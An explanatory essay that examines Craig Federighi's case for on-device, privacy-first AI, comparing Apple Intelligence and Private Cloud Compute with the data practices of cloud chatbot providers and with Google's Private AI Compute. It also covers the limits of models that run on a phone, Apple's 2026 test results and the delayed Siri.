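# Craig Federighi's case for on-device, privacy-first AI

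## What Federighi argues

Craig Federighi is Apple's senior vice president of software engineering. Since 2016 he has publicly argued that software should learn about its users on their own devices where possible, and that nobody should have to give personal data to a company's servers to get useful artificial intelligence. He runs the operating systems for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. According to his official Apple biography, *Craig Federighi*, he also leads the development of Apple's AI models and Siri, and the teams that work on privacy and security, so he is responsible for both the AI and the privacy that his argument tries to reconcile. He first worked at Apple in the 1990s, spent a decade at the e-commerce firm Ariba, and returned in 2009 to lead the Mac's operating system. He took on the iPhone's operating system as well in 2012.

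John Ternus became Apple's chief executive, and Federighi's boss, on September 1, 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *John Ternus just revealed his priorities in first introduction as Apple CEO*). Federighi was still in charge of Apple's AI plans that November, when Ternus reportedly pressed him in a private meeting for a more ambitious roadmap (Levytam, 2026, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*).

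### Models, devices and servers

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through examples and adjusts the parameters until the model can produce useful text or images. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Adding parameters usually makes a model more capable, and it always takes more memory. At two bytes each, 3 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes and 300 billion take up 600, far more memory than any phone has.

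Memory is only part of the problem. John Giannandrea, who then led Apple's machine-learning work, appeared with Federighi on *Live From WWDC 2024* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Talk Show recorded on stage that June. He explained that speed also depends on how fast the device moves data and on the size of its neural engine, the part of the chip built for machine learning. He said an old phone could run Apple's new models in theory, but too slowly to be useful. That was Apple's reason for limiting the features to the iPhone 15 Pro and to iPads and Macs with M-series chips. The host, John Gruber, raised the suspicion that this was a scheme to sell new iPhones. The Apple executives replied that such a scheme would have excluded older iPads and Macs too.

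With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's machine, and the request and the data it uses stay there. With a cloud AI service such as ChatGPT, the device sends the request, and anything the user attaches, to a company's servers, which run the model and return the answer. These servers can run a much bigger model than the device can. The company also receives the user's data, which it could keep or use to train its next model.

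### Before generative AI

Federighi made an early version of his case on June 13, 2016, at Apple's annual developer conference in San Francisco. "We don't build any user profiles," he said, which Hackett (2016), in *Here's How Apple Balances Data Analysis With Privacy*, took as a dig at Google and Facebook. Federighi said Apple did its deep learning on the chips inside the iPhone and the Mac, "keeping your personal data under your control."

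The remarks lasted a couple of minutes and partly answered some people's criticism that Apple's stance on privacy was holding back its machine learning. The developer Marco Arment had recently said he worried that the company was falling behind in AI. Federighi granted that software gets smarter when its makers can see patterns across many users. His solution was differential privacy, a family of statistical methods that add random noise to data so that a company can learn what users do in general without learning what any one of them did. So even in 2016, he did not promise that all data would stay on the phone. He also showed the audience an endorsement from Aaron Roth, an academic authority on the method whom Apple had invited to look at its work. Hackett noted that Federighi did not say whether Apple had paid Roth.

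Federighi stated his principles most fully on December 8, 2020, in a speech to the European Data Protection and Privacy Conference. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Shares Apple's Four Privacy Principles in Conference Keynote* (2020) lists his four rules: collect as little data as possible; process as much as possible on the device; tell people what Apple collects and let them control its use; and keep all of it secure. Most of the speech concerned advertising, location tracking and encrypted messages, and it did not mention AI assistants.

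Federighi justified the first rule by warning that gathering data in one place endangers privacy "no matter who's collecting it and what their intentions might be," according to the full text of his speech in macprime's *Apples Craig Federighi hält Rede an Datenschutz-Konferenz der EU*. This reason matters most for what followed because it applies to Apple too. When Apple later built its own AI servers, it could not consistently ask people to rely on its good intentions, and Federighi did not try to.

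### The 2024 launch

On June 10, 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its operating systems, and Federighi presented the case for it. He said existing chat tools could do a great deal with general knowledge but had very little information about the person using them. Apple's system would draw on personal context, meaning the messages, mail, photos, calendar entries and on-screen content relevant to a user's request. According to Apple's transcript, he said that using such a system should not require people to give up every detail about themselves, to be "warehoused and analyzed in someone's AI cloud."

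Federighi objected to giving up *everything*, and to a company storing and studying it afterwards. His wording would still allow a server that received a few relevant items, used them once and deleted them, and he introduced such a server within minutes.

He also described how the system handles a request. An index on the device keeps track of what is in the user's apps. When a request arrives, the system uses the index to find the relevant items and passes them to a model. The device does the job itself if it can. If the job needs a larger model, the device sends only the relevant data to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system Apple introduced in *Private Cloud Compute*.

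Federighi spent much of that summer explaining this to reporters. He spoke to Fast Company hours after the launch. In September, around the release of the iPhone 16, he spoke to Wired, The Independent and the Australian site EFTM, whose writer had travelled to the United States as a guest of Apple Australia. He mostly repeated the keynote in looser language, but in a few places he conceded more than he had on stage.

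### The argument in five steps

Federighi has never numbered his premises. Put in order, his statements come to this:

1. Useful personal AI needs personal context. In the June 2024 keynote he imagined a meeting that moves to late afternoon on the day of his daughter's play. To tell him whether he will get there in time, an assistant has to know who his daughter is, what she sent him about the play, where the meeting is and what the traffic will be like. AppleInsider, reporting on a talk he gave with Giannandrea that week, has a similar case about a son's baseball game.

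2. Data that a provider holds is exposed, and outsiders can hardly check the provider's promises. The first half dates from June 2020, when he said that data nobody has "can't be breached" or misused, in an interview quoted in iMore's *Craig Federighi talks Apple's privacy news at WWDC in new interview*. The second half is from the 2024 keynote: only the owner of a server can see its software, so a user can neither confirm what the company says nor notice when its practice changes.

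3. Data that stays on the device avoids both problems. "Data that stays on your own device is data that you control," he said in the December 2020 speech. In September 2024 he called this arrangement the "gold standard" in an interview with Andrew Griffin of The Independent (Griffin, in *Apple Intelligence*).

4. When a request does need a server, the server should give the same guarantee, in a form that outsiders can check. He told Wired in September 2024 that extending the phone's guarantees to the cloud had been the project's "mission statement," a remark quoted in AppleInsider's *Craig Federighi talks about the challenges behind keeping Apple Intelligence private*.

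5. So users need not choose between capable AI and privacy. He closed his 2016 remarks by saying that people should have "great features and great privacy," and in December 2020 he called the choice between technology and privacy a "false tradeoff."

The first step is easy to accept for his examples, since no model, however large, can give the time of a daughter's performance without the user's personal data. It is weaker for requests to explain a contract or write a film script, which call for general knowledge and skill. In 2024, Apple handled many of these by offering the user ChatGPT.

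The second step doesn't require rivals to be dishonest, since an honest, well-meaning company can still be hacked or change its policy later. Federighi also criticized competitors. In an interview in Fast Company Middle East's *Apple's top software engineer on AI*, he said, without naming any company, that practices differ a great deal between AI services and that some of their guarantees, "if you can call them that," are limited. This is a factual claim about how particular firms handle data, and the point about exposure would hold even if the claim turned out to be false.

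Step three holds only if the data is secure. Federighi himself said in 2020 that data that is not secure will not stay private. Keeping messages on a phone protects them from the AI provider, but not from somebody who breaks into the phone.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish, and Federighi openly explained why. Apple protects iMessage with end-to-end encryption, so the servers that relay messages can't read them, but a server running a model has to read a request to answer it. He told Wired that Apple therefore had to find another way to reach "a similar level of security." MacStories' *Craig Federighi on Apple's Private Cloud Compute Architecture* quotes the passage at length. The same month, he told EFTM that PCC meets the same privacy standard as the phone. "Similar" is more accurate, because the phone protects data by never sending it to the provider's machines, while PCC's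 protection depends on Apple having built the system correctly and on someone competent having checked it.

Under Apple's design, a user's device will not send a request unless the server's software appears in a public log, which outsiders can inspect. Few users will ever read that log, and Federighi told Griffin that ordinary customers rely on experts to tell them whether Apple's account is true. Talking to EFTM, he compared those experts to the people who read legal disclosures closely on everybody else's behalf. The security researchers and cryptographers whom Wired consulted found the design promising but, as MacStories noted, had not yet spent much time on it.

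The strength of the conclusion depends on what "capable" means. If it means good enough to find a flight number in an email, steps one to three may be nearly enough. If it means as good as the best model available, the argument relies heavily on step four. Federighi did not claim in 2024 that Apple's own models were that good. He told Fast Company that Apple had built a link to ChatGPT because very large frontier models had interesting abilities that some users appreciated.

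Critics argued in 2016 that a company which declines to collect data will build worse AI. Federighi replied to Griffin that a model can learn to recognize trees without seeing any customer's photographs of trees. Apple can commission pictures or acquire public ones, he said, which "may be harder" but is possible. Giannandrea added on The Talk Show that Apple trained its foundation models on public web pages and licensed material, and on no user data. This shows that a company can train a model without its customers' data, but not whether the model keeps up with those from companies that use more data.

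### His claims and Apple's marketing

Apple makes the same case in its publicity, with more superlatives. In its June 10 press release, Apple (2024) said that PCC means users don't have to choose between powerful AI and strong privacy, and called the security of its servers "unprecedented." Federighi, quoted in the release, also ranked the system first, but he qualified the claim with "what we believe is" and added that independent experts can verify the protections. His argument can't be cleanly separated from Apple's publicity, though, because the keynote was a scripted sales event in which he himself announced "a brand-new standard for privacy in AI."

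Sympathetic reporters claimed more than Federighi did. EFTM's writer suggested that Apple may have set the gold standard for AI in the cloud, but Federighi, speaking to The Independent, had used that phrase only for on-device processing. The five steps depend on Apple's system working as he described, not on its being the first or best of its kind.

Federighi never promised AI that runs only on the device. As 9to5Mac summarized the 2024 arrangement, the device does as much as it can, Apple's servers come next, and if they can't help, the system asks the user's permission to send the request to ChatGPT. Once the user agrees, the guarantee in step four no longer applies, and OpenAI's data policy governs what happens next.

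Federighi does not expect faster chips to end this reliance on outside computers. When Fast Company asked whether phones might make PCC unnecessary, he said he could not rule it out. But a phone would still have to look things up, such as whether a restaurant had changed its hours, so he saw a lasting role for "contacting external services." Two years later, in 2026, those services included Google's data centers after Apple extended PCC to them, as its engineers announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

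## What cloud AI companies do with personal data

The second step of Federighi's argument is that personal data is at risk once a provider holds it, even if the provider is honest, and that outsiders can hardly check what happens to it. For consumer chatbots, the companies' policies and recent court records support much of this. The argument is weaker for business customers, and Google now has a server system designed to avoid both problems.

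### Training

Stanford University researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. They coded by hand what each company said it collected, how long it kept the data and whether it trained models on it. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin, because its privacy policy does not mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. The study covers only what companies say they may do, so it can't show what any of them did with a particular person's chat.

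Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would switch to training on chats unless the user opted out. Federighi had warned a year earlier that a provider's practice could change without users noticing, though Anthropic did announce this change.

Google and OpenAI both say that people also review some chats for training, and Google tells users not to type anything confidential. Microsoft was the only one of the six to say that it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. King and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since people reveal a lot about themselves through context. Deleting a chat later may not help much either if a model has already learned from it.

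Most of these companies let users opt out. The study's text reports no clear way to opt out at Google, but its summary table lists one. In ChatGPT, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone." According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it was on by default for personal accounts as of November 2026, and users could turn it off without losing their chat history. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it. It may also use content from sessions in a special access program for cybersecurity work, whatever the setting.

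Businesses get better privacy terms than individuals. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what software developers send through its programming interface. The Stanford researchers describe a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. At OpenAI, though, the division is between organizations and individuals, because training is also on by default for people who pay for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans.

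### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free plan and the paid Go plan.

OpenAI explains how it chooses ads for ChatGPT users in a help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. The system uses the current conversation and basic facts such as the user's general location and language. If ad personalization is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories. Turning personalization off stops that, but the current conversation still influences which ad appears. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics, does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and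 clicks.

European rules are stricter about past chats. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires the user's consent for personalized ads. For generic ads, which use the current chat, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest," a legal ground that doesn't require consent.

Cox (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can also target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or a phone's advertising identifier. The advertiser uploads a list, and OpenAI checks it against its users. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the lists within 24 hours, that at least 25,000 users must match before an advertiser can direct ads to them, and that advertisers can't see who matched.

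OpenAI analyzes people's conversations itself and sells ad placements, without giving the conversations to advertisers. That is still close to what Federighi objected to in 2024, when he spoke of people's lives being "warehoused and analyzed," though OpenAI had no ads at the time.

Chatbot websites can leak data less visibly, through other companies' tracking software. Researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish institute, found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). A title alone can reveal a conversation's topic. Rejecting cookies still left 80.8 percent of the third-party services active.

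### Retention and the courts

The longer a company keeps a chat, the more chances there are for someone to steal it, demand it or find a new use for it. King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, but it kept them for three years, detached from the user's account, if human reviewers had seen them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

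A company may also have to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the order covered even temporary chats and the output that paying developers received through the API, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days.

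OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to preserve what it had already set aside. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This episode supports step two better than any privacy policy does, because for more than four months OpenAI could not delete data as it had told its users it would, even though it had fought the order.

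The plaintiffs then asked for 120 million chat logs and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but on January 5, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the full 20 million, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but thought it was adequately protected. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the material. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones the authorities tap.

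The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and developer customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Those chats went to lawyers and their experts, without names. A California judge went further and ordered that the ChatGPT conversations of the mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, be made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government had sued OpenAI over the shooting. A court can use the same power in less extreme cases, though few people will feel that the shooter's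 privacy should have won in this one.

With on-device processing, a court could still order people to hand over what is on their phones, but the order would go to the phone's owner instead of the AI company, which would have nothing to give. The owner would usually know about the order and could contest it.

Privacy depends on where the model runs as well as where the files are stored. In a trademark case brought by Airbnb, the defendant, Alan Tillman, gave a desktop AI agent tied to his ChatGPT account access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential documents. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Kansas magistrate judge ruled on December 2, 2026, that he had still submitted them to an AI service, which violated the court's protective order. The ruling interprets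 one order, but many people probably share Tillman's idea that an AI tool is "local" if the files stay on the user's drive.

### Checking the companies' word

Users can read the policies with some patience, though the Stanford team needed six documents to work out what OpenAI does with chats. Finding out whether a company follows its policy is much harder, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to try. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on the allegation. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying that it may disclose prompts to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported. If that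 argument succeeds, users will have consented to terms they probably never read.

### Google's sealed servers

In June 2026, Federighi and Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, still presented on-device processing and PCC as what sets Apple apart. According to iClarified, they told the journalist Laurie Segall that personal context stays under the user's control and does not become part of a company profile. By then, Google had been making a very similar promise for seven months.

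Google already ran small models, called Gemini Nano, on its Pixel phones (*Google says new cloud-based "Private AI Compute" is just as secure*). On November 11, 2025, it added Private AI Compute for jobs too big for the phone. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promised that no one but the user, "not even Google," could access personal data sent there. Google first used the system to help Magic Cue, a Pixel feature that offers suggestions, and to summarize recordings in more languages.

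Google uses confidential computing, hardware that shields data from a server's operator while the server processes it. The phone connects over an encrypted link to servers with AMD chips that divide memory into encrypted segments. Only the virtual machine assigned to a segment can read it, so Google's server-management software cannot (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Before connecting, the phone checks the server by attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. Those servers then check the machines that run the Gemini model, which use Google's own chips. Google's technical brief calls this "transitive trust" because the phone checks the first server and relies on it to check the next.

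Traffic also passes through relays run by other companies to hide where a request came from. The security firm NCC Group assessed the system between April and September 2025 and found that, under certain conditions, someone could use the timing of traffic through those relays to unmask users. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once that the signal is noisy, according to The Hacker News (2025).

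Private AI Compute originally kept no data after a task ended. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's plan, announced in September 2026, to add a memory that works across a user's devices. Google would store each person's context on its servers in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. To answer a request, a sealed part of the server would decrypt the data, use it, save anything new and encrypt it again. Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, so that devices can verify the software before they send anything. Google's examples, such as reading assembly instructions through smart glasses and continuing on a laptop, are not yet products.

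If the memory works as described, Google will be storing personal data that it can't read. Federighi's 2024 phrase would then be half right, because the data would be warehoused but not analyzed. A mistake in the design would also harm users more than it does now, because the server would hold months of context rather than one request.

Private AI Compute therefore removes much of the contrast between Apple and Google as companies. Apple has itself accepted that Google can run sealed servers, since part of PCC now runs on Google Cloud. The contrast between products remains, because the retention periods and human review that the Stanford researchers found apply to the Gemini chatbot, and a promise about Magic Cue does not protect people using that chatbot.

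### Who pays for privacy

In May 2019, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to Apple in The New York Times, writing that privacy "cannot be a luxury good" reserved for people who can afford premium products. He promised Google would never sell personal information to third parties (quoted in Madigan, 2019, *Google's Sundar Pichai*). He also said Google cared as much about people with low-cost phones as about those with expensive ones, according to Pixel Envy's *Unpacking Google's Apparent Turnaround on Privacy*.

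Federighi answered that month in an interview with Griffin of The Independent. "I don't buy into the luxury good dig," he said, adding that Apple wanted to make products that "everyone should have" (MacRumors, *Craig Federighi Responds to Google's Subtle 'Luxury Good' Dig*, 2019). He welcomed rivals' kind words about privacy but said people should look at a company's culture, values and business model, which "don't change overnight." Gruber added that ads can pay for free products without invading privacy, but that such ads earn less (Daring Fireball, *The Independent on Apple and Privacy*, 2019).

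Neither reply deals with the price of the phone. Pichai's point has arguably grown stronger since. When Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, the only iPhones on sale that could run it were the 15 Pro models. OpenAI makes a similar case for its ads in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), saying they help keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion people a week. But the cloud companies also limit access to privacy. ChatGPT users can avoid ads without paying, but they get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation.

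### Apple by the same standard

Under its 2024 arrangement with OpenAI, Apple sent some requests, with the user's permission, to ChatGPT, the kind of service Federighi warned about. According to Apple's press release that June, the system hid the user's IP address, and OpenAI would not store the requests. ChatGPT's data policies applied to anyone who linked an account, and those policies allow training on user data by default.

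For people without a linked account, these terms are much better than a chatbot's usual ones. They still depend on OpenAI keeping its promises, because an iPhone can't check OpenAI's servers the way it checks PCC. The 2025 preservation order showed that a court can override a promise to delete data, though it can't make a company preserve a request it never stored.

Apple also has a commercial interest in this argument. Meyer (2018), in *'It's a Bunch of Bunk.'*, noted that Google depends more on user data for targeting ads, while Apple sells expensive devices. If people believe that private AI needs a powerful phone, Apple sells more powerful phones. Federighi partly invited this objection in 2019. He said that "morally, we have no desire" to collect such data, a remark quoted by Cult of Mac, but he also cited business models as a reason to doubt Apple's rivals, and readers can judge Apple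 by the same standard.

Federighi's 2020 argument was better because it said that accumulating data is dangerous whatever the collector intends. Apple's commercial interest in that claim doesn't affect whether it is true, and the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI's help pages and a federal court in New York. Neither OpenAI nor the court has a stake in iPhone sales. Apple's interest is more useful for predicting what the company will leave out. It has little reason to tell customers that they can turn off training in ChatGPT, or that it is probably already off in their employer's account.

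## What a model on a phone can and cannot do

The third step of Federighi's argument is that personal data avoids the risks of the cloud if it stays on the user's device. This helps only with requests the device can handle by itself, so its value depends on how good a model a phone can run.

### Working memory

A phone keeps apps, photos and files in flash storage, which is large but slow. It also has a smaller amount of fast working memory (DRAM) for data the processor is using. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the processor has to read the parameters in use. Reading them from flash each time would take far too long, so they normally all have to fit in working memory, alongside the operating system and the user's open apps.

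Engineers can shrink a model by using fewer bits for each parameter, which usually costs some accuracy. Apple compressed its 2026 models this way and trained them to cope with the lower precision. The sums are simple if one assumes 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

| Parameters in working memory | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB |
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB |
| 4 billion | 2 GB |
| 20 billion | 10 GB |
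| 300 billion | 150 GB |

On a phone with 12 GB of working memory, a 20-billion-parameter model would leave 2 GB for everything else. This helps explain why most consumer on-device models have only a few billion parameters, as 9to5Mac observed. AFM 3 Core, the smaller of Apple's two on-device models, is typical, with 3 billion parameters that it uses in full for every token.

### How 20 billion parameters fit on a phone

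Apple's larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters but keeps most of them out of working memory at any one time. It is a variation on the mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of the network into blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. This saves computation but usually not memory, because a standard mixture-of-experts model chooses experts separately for each token and so needs all of them ready in working memory.

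Apple's version works like this:

1. The full model sits in flash storage, where it would take up 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small separate part of the model processes it and selects a set of experts.
3. The phone copies those experts into working memory. There they join the shared experts, which are parameters that the model uses whatever the prompt. Together they make up an ordinary small model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which needs 0.5 to 2 GB.
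4. This small model writes the answer. Every so often the system selects experts again and swaps in any that are missing.

Apple doesn't choose experts token by token because loading them that often would take too long. Suppose, to use made-up but plausible numbers, that flash storage can deliver 2 GB a second and each new selection means loading half a gigabyte. Loading then takes a quarter of a second. Most people would hardly notice that delay once per prompt, but repeating it for every token would add 75 seconds to a 300-token answer. Apple reduces the loading further by making a high proportion of the active parameters shared.

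The number of active parameters depends on the feature. Dictation and Siri's new voices use 1 billion, while harder tasks can use up to 4 billion. The model can store much more knowledge than AFM 3 Core, but it applies at most 4 billion parameters to any one token, so it is unlikely to match a conventional model that uses all 20 billion. If an answer changes subject halfway through, the model may also have to use unsuitable experts until the next selection.

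MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* (2026) dates the Apple researchers' paper on the technique, called instruction-following pruning, to January 2025. The MacStories writer called the result one of the most interesting on-device models in a while, but still wanted to see how well it worked in practice.

Only some Apple devices can run the stronger on-device model. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Macs, the iPhone 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the iPhone Air, but not the standard iPhone 17. Pichai's complaint about privacy as a luxury good applies in a milder form, since people with cheaper iPhones have a weaker model on the device and so more reason to rely on a server.

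### Apple's test results

When Apple announced the models in June 2026, it published results from its own human graders, who judged how well each answer followed instructions, how truthful it was and how well it was presented. In the main tests, they compared answers from a new model and its 2025 predecessor side by side. They preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6 percent of text prompts and the older model's on 23.3 percent, and presumably had no preference on the remaining 31.1 percent.

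Apple included these ties in some of its results but not in others. The last column below excludes them from all of the results so that the results can be compared.

| New model and task | Preferred new | Preferred old | New model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Core, understanding images | not given | not given | over 61% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 72% |
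| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 80% |

AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers, improved on its predecessor by much more than AFM 3 Core, the phone model, improved on its own. That could mean that the gap between server and phone has widened, or that the 2025 server model was poor for its size. A test of the phone model against the server model would settle this, but Apple did not report one. It also did not report a test of either model against ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the gains over its older models don't show whether Apple is still behind.

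The results for AFM 3 Core Advanced are even more limited. Besides dictation, Apple tested the model's speaking voice, which scored 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the existing system. Both tests used the 1-billion-parameter setting. Apple gave no scores for how well the model writes, reasons or answers questions with 4 billion parameters active. Those scores would be the best evidence of how much personal AI can stay on a phone.

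When Apple compared its two server models, graders were about 10 percent more satisfied with text answers from AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the largest model, than with those from AFM 3 Cloud. The difference was 14 percent for mathematics. These are modest gains for a model that needs Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, though it could have a much larger advantage on the hardest prompts, because these figures are averages over many prompts.

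Standard benchmarks, sets of test questions that many companies use, could help outsiders compare Apple's models with others more precisely. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Apple had not disclosed benchmark performance. Apple promised benchmarks and updated evaluations in a technical report later that summer. Its June figures were provisional because they described models still in development. The year before, Apple (2025) revised the figures in its announcement when it published that year's technical report on July 17.

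### What the phone sends to a server

The phone, not the user, chooses between its own model and PCC. In an October 2024 interview with Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, Federighi said Apple designed PCC so that people would not have to think about how much computing a feature needs or whether using it would affect their privacy, according to BGR's *Apple exec pulls back the curtain* (2024).

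Federighi's example of a job for the server was summarizing a long document. He said the phone could attempt it, but the server would do it faster and better. So the phone also sends away jobs it could do itself if a server would do them noticeably better, and Apple decides how much better is enough. This is reasonable if Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is as private as Federighi says, but otherwise users lose some privacy for a better summary without choosing to.

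The phone also picks the personal data that goes with a request to PCC. It encrypts that data and leaves out the user's identity, as Federighi and Giannandrea explained in TechRadar's *"It is very early innings here," says Apple's Craig Federighi* (2024). Giannandrea said the phone's "rich understanding" of what is on it would keep growing. This division of labor suits a small model, because finding the right email among thousands depends more on access to the emails than on great intelligence. It also means that the answer can go wrong before the server is involved. If the phone misses the message that changed a meeting time, even a very capable model on the server will plan around the old time.

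Federighi did not say in either account what share of requests stay on the phone. He told TechRadar that outside models such as ChatGPT might be better than Apple's at everyday questions like what to cook with a given set of ingredients. He added that "even hallucinations," or things a model makes up, "are useful; you end up with a bizarre meal."

How Apple divides work among its 2026 models is a better clue to what a phone can't do. Apple assigns AFM 3 Cloud Pro complex reasoning and "agentic tool use," in which a model operates apps and other software to carry out a task. Siri AI's most ambitious feature is a form of agentic tool use. According to the research firm IDC (2026), it can read across a user's messages, photos and files and carry out multi-step tasks in different apps. Siri may do simpler tasks on the device, but Apple's description suggests that the hardest ones need a server.

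Long tasks are difficult for small models because errors compound. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake about 90 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to about 60 percent. This difference hardly matters when someone asks for a flight number, but it can make an assistant too unreliable to rebook the flight.

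On-device models have uses beyond Siri. Apple lets other companies' apps use its on-device model, so each app doesn't have to add several gigabytes of parameters to the user's phone. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, this should attract developers, since few apps could practically include a model of that size. In 2026 Apple announced that developers could use the same software framework with other models, including Claude and Gemini. If an app uses one of these on the model maker's servers, the request leaves the phone, and Apple's rules for its own models do not protect it.

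### The Siri delay

Critics in 2016 thought Apple's stance on privacy would leave it with worse AI, and the delay of a new Siri later became the best evidence for their view. In June 2024 Apple showed a version of Siri that could use personal context and expected to release it by the end of that year. It missed that date, and a year later Fortune published *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025). Fortune (2026) wrote that many people considered the launch of Apple Intelligence a misstep because features were late and Apple had promised too much.

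Federighi said in June 2025 that Apple's first architecture for the new Siri was too limited to reach the quality the company wanted. That spring, he said, Apple had decided to move entirely to a second architecture it was already planning. MacRumors reported that this decision delayed the features by up to another year. Federighi insisted that the first version had worked, but not well enough, and that the second was running too. He would not demonstrate either, as Pixel Envy pointed out in *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features*. He also complained about the coverage, saying that the missing parts of Siri had taken up 4 percent of the 2024 event.

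Privacy is not part of this explanation. But Federighi had said for years that people could have both great features and great privacy, so he would have been unlikely to name privacy as the cause.

It may have played some part. Federighi told Stern that other companies had not built anything like PCC partly because it is hard to do, so Apple took on a large engineering job that its rivals could skip. They could also send every request to their biggest model, while Apple had to make small ones work.

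Apple's remedy gives the critics more support. In January 2026 it agreed to base its own models on Google's Gemini models. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, called the resulting models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini," according to DeepLearning.AI's article. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. Apple says it trains on no private data from its own users, and distillation doesn't change that. But the Stanford study of privacy policies found that Google appears to train on people's chats by default. If Gemini was trained on those chats, Apple's models have benefited indirectly from the kind of data collection that Apple avoids.

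This weakens Federighi's 2024 reply that a company can always commission pictures of trees. Apple could train a usable model without its customers' data, but when it wanted a much better model, it turned to Google, which has fewer scruples about data. But Google also has far more experience with very large models, and its chat logs may have contributed little to Gemini's quality.

The strongest evidence against the critics is that Apple launched Siri AI in 2026 without relaxing its rule on training data or starting to store people's requests. Fortune reported that Siri AI delivers the improvements Apple had promised in 2024. The architecture and the models changed in the meantime, which fits Federighi's account. Privacy probably made the work harder and slower, but it can't explain why Apple advertised features that were not ready, which did much of the damage to its reputation.

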